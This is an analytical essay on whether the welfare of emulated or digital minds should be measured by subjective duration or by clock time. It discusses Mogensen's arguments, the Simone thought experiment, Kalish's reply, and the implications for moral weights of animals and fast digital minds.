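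A step-counter would hope for this result, but it holds only if the listener notices the same number of quanta each time. Suppose an emulation spends three simulated hours at a fun party and three at a dull one. The machine runs the same number of steps for each party, and each contains 21,600 quanta, but the fun one feels much shorter. Mogensen suggests that we could count every quantum, whether or not anyone notices it. Both parties would then have the same length, and that length would depend only on the experiences they contain. But the emulation could still truthfully report that the fun party felt shorter, so this length would not be how long either party felt.

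## Welfare and the same life run at different speeds (2023–2026)

If emulations can suffer, it could matter enormously how we measure the length of their pain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. They think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. If such a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they think we should count the subjective years when we ask how much well-being it gains from living longer.

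Running a mind faster takes more hardware, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that at moderate speeds, twice the spending would buy roughly twice as many subjective years. Humans usually can't buy extra life at close to that rate. The extra years would go to a mind that already exists, so they should also appeal to people who want to benefit existing individuals but see no value in creating new ones.

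Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give the formula "wall-clock time × speed of computation" for subjective duration. By this formula, an emulation in pain for one clock hour at *k* = 1,000 suffers for 1,000 subjective hours. They also tentatively propose that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, and that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. On their view, a machine at *k* = 1,000 that simulates the same painful hour 1,000 times in a row produces 1,000 hours of pain in one clock hour. If pain is measured by the clock, the total is only one hour, the same as for a single run at *k* = 1.

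Mogensen challenged the subjective measure in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a working paper from November 2023 that the journal *Noûs* published in 2025. He argues against the claim that when two pains are equally intense and equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is worse. He doesn't try to prove that clock time is the right measure. In the 2023 version, he called it more plausible than it first appears, but gave some credence to the idea that neither felt duration nor clock duration matters fundamentally.

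### Why felt duration might not matter

Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five. Mogensen points out that this mistake doesn't make them any better off. So if subjective duration matters, it must be felt duration rather than judged duration. He thinks we have only a hazy idea of what felt duration is, so he considers two theories of it and argues that a longer felt duration wouldn't make a pain worse in itself on either theory.

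The first theory, which Phillips and Valtteri Arstila use to explain why time seems to slow in a crisis, is that an event feels longer when our thoughts race during it. Mogensen finds this plausible, but he doesn't think a pain gets worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, for example if the sufferer keeps imagining disasters, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

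This seems right about Phillips's falling climber. But when a whole emulation speeds up, the processes behind its pain speed up along with its thoughts. A step-counter can agree that racing thoughts alone add no pain and still believe that an hour at *k* = 1,000 contains more pain than an hour at *k* = 1.

On Mogensen's second theory, which Merino-Rajme defends, felt duration depends on how many units of experience an event takes up. Mogensen argues that the number of units can't be what fundamentally matters, because a mind could also have continuous experience that isn't divided into units. We would then have to say that a minute of its pain contains no units, uncountably many, or just one. If we say one, eight hours of pain would be no worse for this mind than a single second, as long as it was unconscious before and after. Mogensen concludes that we need some other reason to think that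 more units make a pain worse.

One possible reason is that a mind with more units per second notices finer changes in its pain. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and a slower mind feels only the average, 5. If badness equals the square of intensity, the faster mind's pain has an average badness of 34 and the slower mind's has 25. But we don't know that slower minds average their pains like this, and noticing finer changes wouldn't make a pain of constant intensity any worse.

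### The limit on pains with gaps

The other possible reason is that consciousness may switch on and off without our noticing. Suppose a pain comes in bursts that each last *x*, with an unconscious gap of *y* after each one. If time feels slower when the bursts come more often, and each burst still lasts *x*, the gaps must shrink and pain fills more of every minute. Pain filled *x*/(*x* + *y*) of each minute to begin with and can fill at most the whole minute, so it can get worse by a factor of at most (*x* + *y*)/*x*.

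Nobody knows whether such gaps exist or how long they would last, but a made-up example shows how the limit works. If each burst lasts 20 milliseconds and each gap 30, there are 20 bursts a second and pain fills 24 seconds of every minute. If the bursts come twice as often, each gap shrinks to 5 milliseconds and pain fills 48 seconds. At 2.5 times the original rate, the gaps disappear and the pain can't get any worse in this way.

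For a pain to become a thousand times worse, the 20-millisecond bursts would have to start out about 20 seconds apart, and for it to become a million times worse, more than five and a half hours apart. Speeding up an emulation wouldn't even produce the factor of 2.5, because it shortens the bursts as well as the gaps. At *k* = 1,000, each burst lasts 0.02 milliseconds and each gap 0.03, so pain still fills 24 seconds of every clock minute.

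Mogensen adds that this proposal doesn't really support felt duration. The pain gets worse because more clock time contains pain, so clock time is still the measure.

He also wrote a summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, for the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Michael St. Jules pointed out that the limit disappears if the bursts have no duration. Their total duration is then zero however many there are, so we can only measure the pain by counting them, and twice as many bursts would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen called this an interesting objection. But if an experience lasts as long as the physical process that realises it, an instantaneous burst would require an instantaneous process, and nothing a brain or a computer does is instantaneous.

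The summary also includes Mogensen's reply to an argument by Jason Schukraft, whose research shaped how Rethink Priorities compares the welfare of different animals. When two people receive the same electric shock, what matters is how bad the pain feels, not how strong the shock is. Schukraft asks why we shouldn't treat duration the same way. Mogensen replies that we should, but that this doesn't favour felt duration. If you touch a hot stove, what matters is how long the pain lasts, not how long your hand was on the stove, and we can time the pain by the clock.

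### Simone's life

Many people still feel sure that subjective time is what counts, and Mogensen thinks their strongest reason comes from imagining one life at several speeds. In this thought experiment, tiny probes record all activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth to her death. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer several times. Some runs finish in under an hour and others take decades. Every run goes through the same computations, and we assume each one creates a new person with exactly Simone's experiences.

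If Simone lived for 80 years, a one-hour run has a speed factor of about 700,000. A week of toothache then takes less than a second of clock time, but the simulated Simone still goes through all of it. Mogensen reports that many people find it extremely natural to think that speed makes no difference to how good the life is, at least as far as that depends on how her experiences feel. Because clock time varies enormously between runs and felt duration doesn't, they conclude that felt duration is what counts.

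Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that if the lives were equally good, felt duration would be a plausible explanation. But he doesn't think we should believe they are, and he replies to two arguments for believing it.

### Which moments match?

The first argument is that none of the simulated Simones can tell which run she is in. If the people who have two experiences can't tell them apart, it seems neither experience can feel better or worse than the other.

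Mogensen replies that we first need to know what makes two extended experiences indistinguishable. A minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain may end exactly as six minutes of pain would, but the two are alike only in their final minute. So we have to compare the whole experiences, and to do that we must decide which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other.

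If we match the two runs by the clock, their experiences are easy to tell apart, because ten minutes in, Simone is 13 years old in the one-hour run and a newborn in the run at ordinary speed. If we instead match moments at which she is the same age, the runs are indistinguishable. Mogensen objects that matching by age seems to presuppose that subjective time is what matters, although he admits that matching by the clock presupposes the opposite.

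To avoid taking sides, we could say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is *some* way to pair their moments so that the subject can't tell the members of any pair apart. Mogensen tests this with a mind that has a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. It remembers only the last few milliseconds, so it never knows how long the pain has lasted. Suppose the same mind has the same pain for two seconds instead. We can pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the mind can't tell the two moments in any pair apart. If indistinguishable pains are equally bad, the longer pain is no worse, which Mogensen thinks is clearly false.

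A commenter on the summary pointed out that we can pair every number between 0 and 1 with a number between 0 and 2, and asked why pairing should be a better test for experiences than for the lengths of ranges. Mogensen answered that his definition also requires the subject to be unable to tell the paired moments apart.

Lee used the same sort of pairing to argue that a longer pain need not feel any different in itself. Mogensen rejects any principle that implies a longer pain isn't worse, because he is less sure of the principle than he is that a longer pain is worse.

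The two could both be right. Perhaps the longer pain feels no different, and is worse only because it lasts longer by the clock. Lee describes a measure of this kind, which psychologists and economists have used, that adds up a pain's intensity over clock time. But he thinks most people would reject it on reflection, because of cases like the sped-up hour of pain.

Mogensen's example also doesn't specify how many steps each mind runs, which matters to step-counters. The mind in pain for two seconds might run twice as many steps as the mind in pain for one, or it might run the same steps at half the speed. If it runs twice as many, step-counters will agree that its pain is worse. If it runs the same steps more slowly, the example is a miniature version of Simone's life, and we can't assume that the slower run is worse. So Mogensen has shown that pairing moments isn't enough to make two pains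 equally bad, but not that a pain gets worse when a machine runs it more slowly.

Someone who thinks that Simone's lives are equally good could therefore ask for a stricter pairing, in which matching stretches must also contain the same steps. Simone's runs meet this requirement, but pains that take different numbers of steps don't. The stricter pairing presupposes nothing about subjective time, but it does depend on the idea that the same computation always has the same value, which needs a separate argument. It no longer depends on what the subject can tell, because a mind with almost no memory doesn't know how many steps it has run.

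### A model without timing

Mogensen's second opponent argues that if the mind is the kind of computation a Turing machine performs, the time each step takes can't affect how good or bad an experience is, because the model doesn't include the duration of steps.

Mogensen thinks this mistakes a limitation of the model for a fact about minds. Critics of computational theories of mind have long objected that thinking takes place in real time, while Turing machines have no timing. Defenders reply that we can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to carry out each operation. Neither side concludes from the model's lack of timing that timing doesn't matter.

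This is a good reply, but it leaves the question open, just as a map that shows no heights leaves open whether the land is flat or hilly. Mogensen accepts this. In a forum discussion of his paper, he explained that he had meant only to show that one argument for ignoring clock time was bad.

Mogensen was replying to a commenter who thought the argument didn't need computers. The commenter described two brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other, and thought that any plausible theory should give their experiences the same value. Mogensen answered that if we reach this conclusion from a model of the brain that leaves out time, we are again drawing it from a gap in the model. When the commenter asked what such a model fails to explain about consciousness, Mogensen said it was how experience unfolds in time, but he allowed that we might doubt whether clock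 time matters ethically.

Mogensen's answer seems to miss part of the commenter's point. The two brains aren't models, and we know exactly how long each event in them takes. Someone can know this and still judge that the faster brain suffers just as much. Mogensen hasn't refuted that judgement, though the commenter gives him no reason to share it.

Another commenter, Vasco, suggested that a digital mind's experience might be a sum of separate states, so that speeding it up makes no strict sense. But in Vasco's example, slowing down a sequence of four moments, two of them conscious, produced eight moments, four of them conscious, and therefore twice the welfare. So dividing time into separate moments doesn't by itself favour counting steps. We still have to decide whether a state counts once, or once for every moment it lasts.

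*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to the idea that computers could be conscious, describes a more radical way of adding time. It treats correct timing as part of the computing task itself, so a machine that goes through the right steps at the wrong times hasn't done the task. If we measure the timing in seconds, Simone's fast and slow runs are different computations, and the second argument's premise is false. The argument is unaffected if we instead measure timing against events in her simulated world, because every run is then correctly timed.

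### What the inheritance principle would add

Mogensen doesn't rely on the inheritance principle. He calls it controversial and says that someone who rejects it can still think a theory of consciousness has to include time. But the principle bears on his opponents' claim that every run contains the same experiences, which he grants.

Suppose absolute inheritance is true, experience presents durations in seconds, and an experience lasts as long as the process that realises it. Then in the one-hour run, Simone hears a two-second tone as lasting about 3 microseconds. Her experiences differ from run to run, so nobody could argue that the lives are equally good on the grounds that they contain the same experiences.

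The two measures of pain would also match, at least for pains short enough to fit into one experience. If a pain lasts 3 microseconds and also seems to last 3 microseconds, it makes no difference which duration we count. On this view, Shulman and Bostrom's fast minds would get no more welfare out of an hour than we do. But we would have to believe that changing the speed of the hardware transforms what Simone experiences without her being able to notice. Anyone who finds that harder to accept than the failure of absolute inheritance still faces Mogensen's original question, as does Phillips, who denies that experience presents seconds.

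As long as each run keeps to one speed, Simone's experiences come in the same order and proportions in every run, so order and relative inheritance make no difference to her. If pleasure fills twice as much of her life as pain in one run, it does so in all of them. Someone who adds up feelings by clock time will therefore agree that if one of the lives contains more pleasure than pain, they all do, but will think that running slowly makes a good life better and a bad one worse.

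Measuring by the clock can reverse the balance of pleasure and pain when the speed changes. Suppose an emulation has 30 simulated hours of pleasure and 20 simulated hours of equally intense pain. If the machine runs at *k* = 2 during the pleasures and *k* = 1 during the pains, the clock records 15 hours of pleasure and 20 of pain. By the clock, there is now more pain than pleasure, although the machine has run the same steps and the emulation remembers a mostly pleasant time. This could happen by accident on a shared computer, if other people happened to need it whenever the emulation was in pain.

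Relative inheritance does matter here. Suppose that a short pleasure and the short pain after it would seem equally long at a constant speed. With the change of speed, the experience of the pleasure lasts half as long as that of the pain, so relative inheritance implies that the pleasure seems shorter. The emulation's experience would then match the clock, at least for events close enough together for the emulation to compare them in experience. If relative inheritance is false, the pleasure and the pain can still seem equally long, and someone who measures by the clock must still say that the pain counts for twice as much.

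### Do slow runs contain more experience?

All this assumes that a slower run contains more clock time filled with experience. Another commenter on Mogensen's summary questioned this. Lowering a processor's clock speed makes it wait longer between rounds of signals but doesn't slow the signals themselves. The commenter thought this waiting had no more moral importance than a period of unconsciousness.

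Mogensen leaves room for a similar view in a note to his paper. If consciousness comes in bursts separated by gaps, he says, we might deny that Simone's experiences fill such different amounts of clock time in the different runs of her life. Suppose the processor works for 0.2 nanoseconds in each cycle, and starts a new cycle every 0.25 nanoseconds in a fast run and every 250 nanoseconds in a slow one. The slow run takes a thousand times as long, but the processor works for the same total time in both. If only that time counts, the two lives are equally good even when we measure them by the clock.

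This would help only when a machine slows down by waiting. Faster circuits would also shorten the time it spends working, and a human brain isn't slow because it pauses between cycles. Simone also probably doesn't lose consciousness whenever the processor waits, since the waits would fall within each of her experiences, like a pause in the middle of a tone.

### Kalish's reply

The longest reply to Mogensen is a master's thesis on the same forum, Kalish's *The Subject in Subjective Time* (2024). Kalish asks you to imagine that someone lifts a headset off your head and tells you that your whole life so far was an arcade game that lasted a few minutes while your brain ran at enormous speed. Kalish doubts you could believe that all your joys and sufferings counted for only those few minutes.

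You might react differently if you learned that the game had only given you false memories of a long life. But Kalish admits it is hard to explain why the first case is so different. Someone who counts minutes and someone who counts decades can agree about how good or bad every moment was and disagree only about how to add them up.

Kalish's explanation depends on what we think well-being is. If we treat it as a quantity in the universe that people merely contain, it is natural to add it up over clock time. If *E*(*t*) is how good or bad things are for someone at clock time *t*, the total is ∫*E*(*t*) d*t*. We could instead start from the person and ask how much well-being happens to them. Kalish suggests measuring "how much" of a person there is by how far their stream of thought has advanced, *T*(*t*). The total then becomes ∫*E*(*t*)*T*′(*t*) d*t*, where *T*′(*t*) is the rate at which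 the stream advances.

For Simone, suppose *E* stays the same throughout a life that would take *L* years at ordinary speed. A run at speed *k* takes *L*/*k* years, so the first total is *EL*/*k*, which shrinks as the machine speeds up. In the second total, *T*′ equals *k* and cancels the division by *k*, so the result is *EL* at every speed.

Kalish reports Mogensen's objection that we might equally well identify ourselves with our feelings as with our thoughts. It then isn't clear why the speed of our thoughts should affect how much pain we have. This objection is serious if someone's thoughts alone speed up. But the processes behind Simone's feelings also run *k* times as fast, so the second total is the same whether we use thoughts or feelings.

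But we still need a reason to multiply by the rate. Kalish points out that a brain running faster fires more neurons and processes more hormone molecules in an hour, and we readily say that more has happened in it. Kalish thinks we could measure experience in the same way. That works if pain is like the firing of neurons, which we count. If pain is more like a fever, which has a level and a duration, then two hours of it are twice as long as one, however many neurons fire. Kalish doesn't settle which comparison is better, and describes the thesis as an incomplete answer to Mogensen.

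In 2020 Schukraft gave a 70% chance that animals differ in the rate of subjective experience in ways that matter morally. Mogensen thinks 10–30% is more plausible, though he says his view isn't very stable. He is more sceptical than Schukraft that the differences matter, but no more sceptical that they exist. He would therefore give less weight than Schukraft's view suggests to animals like the pied flycatcher, a small bird that can see a light flicker at up to 146 flashes a second, and more to leatherback turtles, whose limit is 15. He thinks the reduction should be significant for fast digital minds, where speeds could differ by factors of thousands or millions, and that it could greatly lower our estimate of their contribution to total future welfare.
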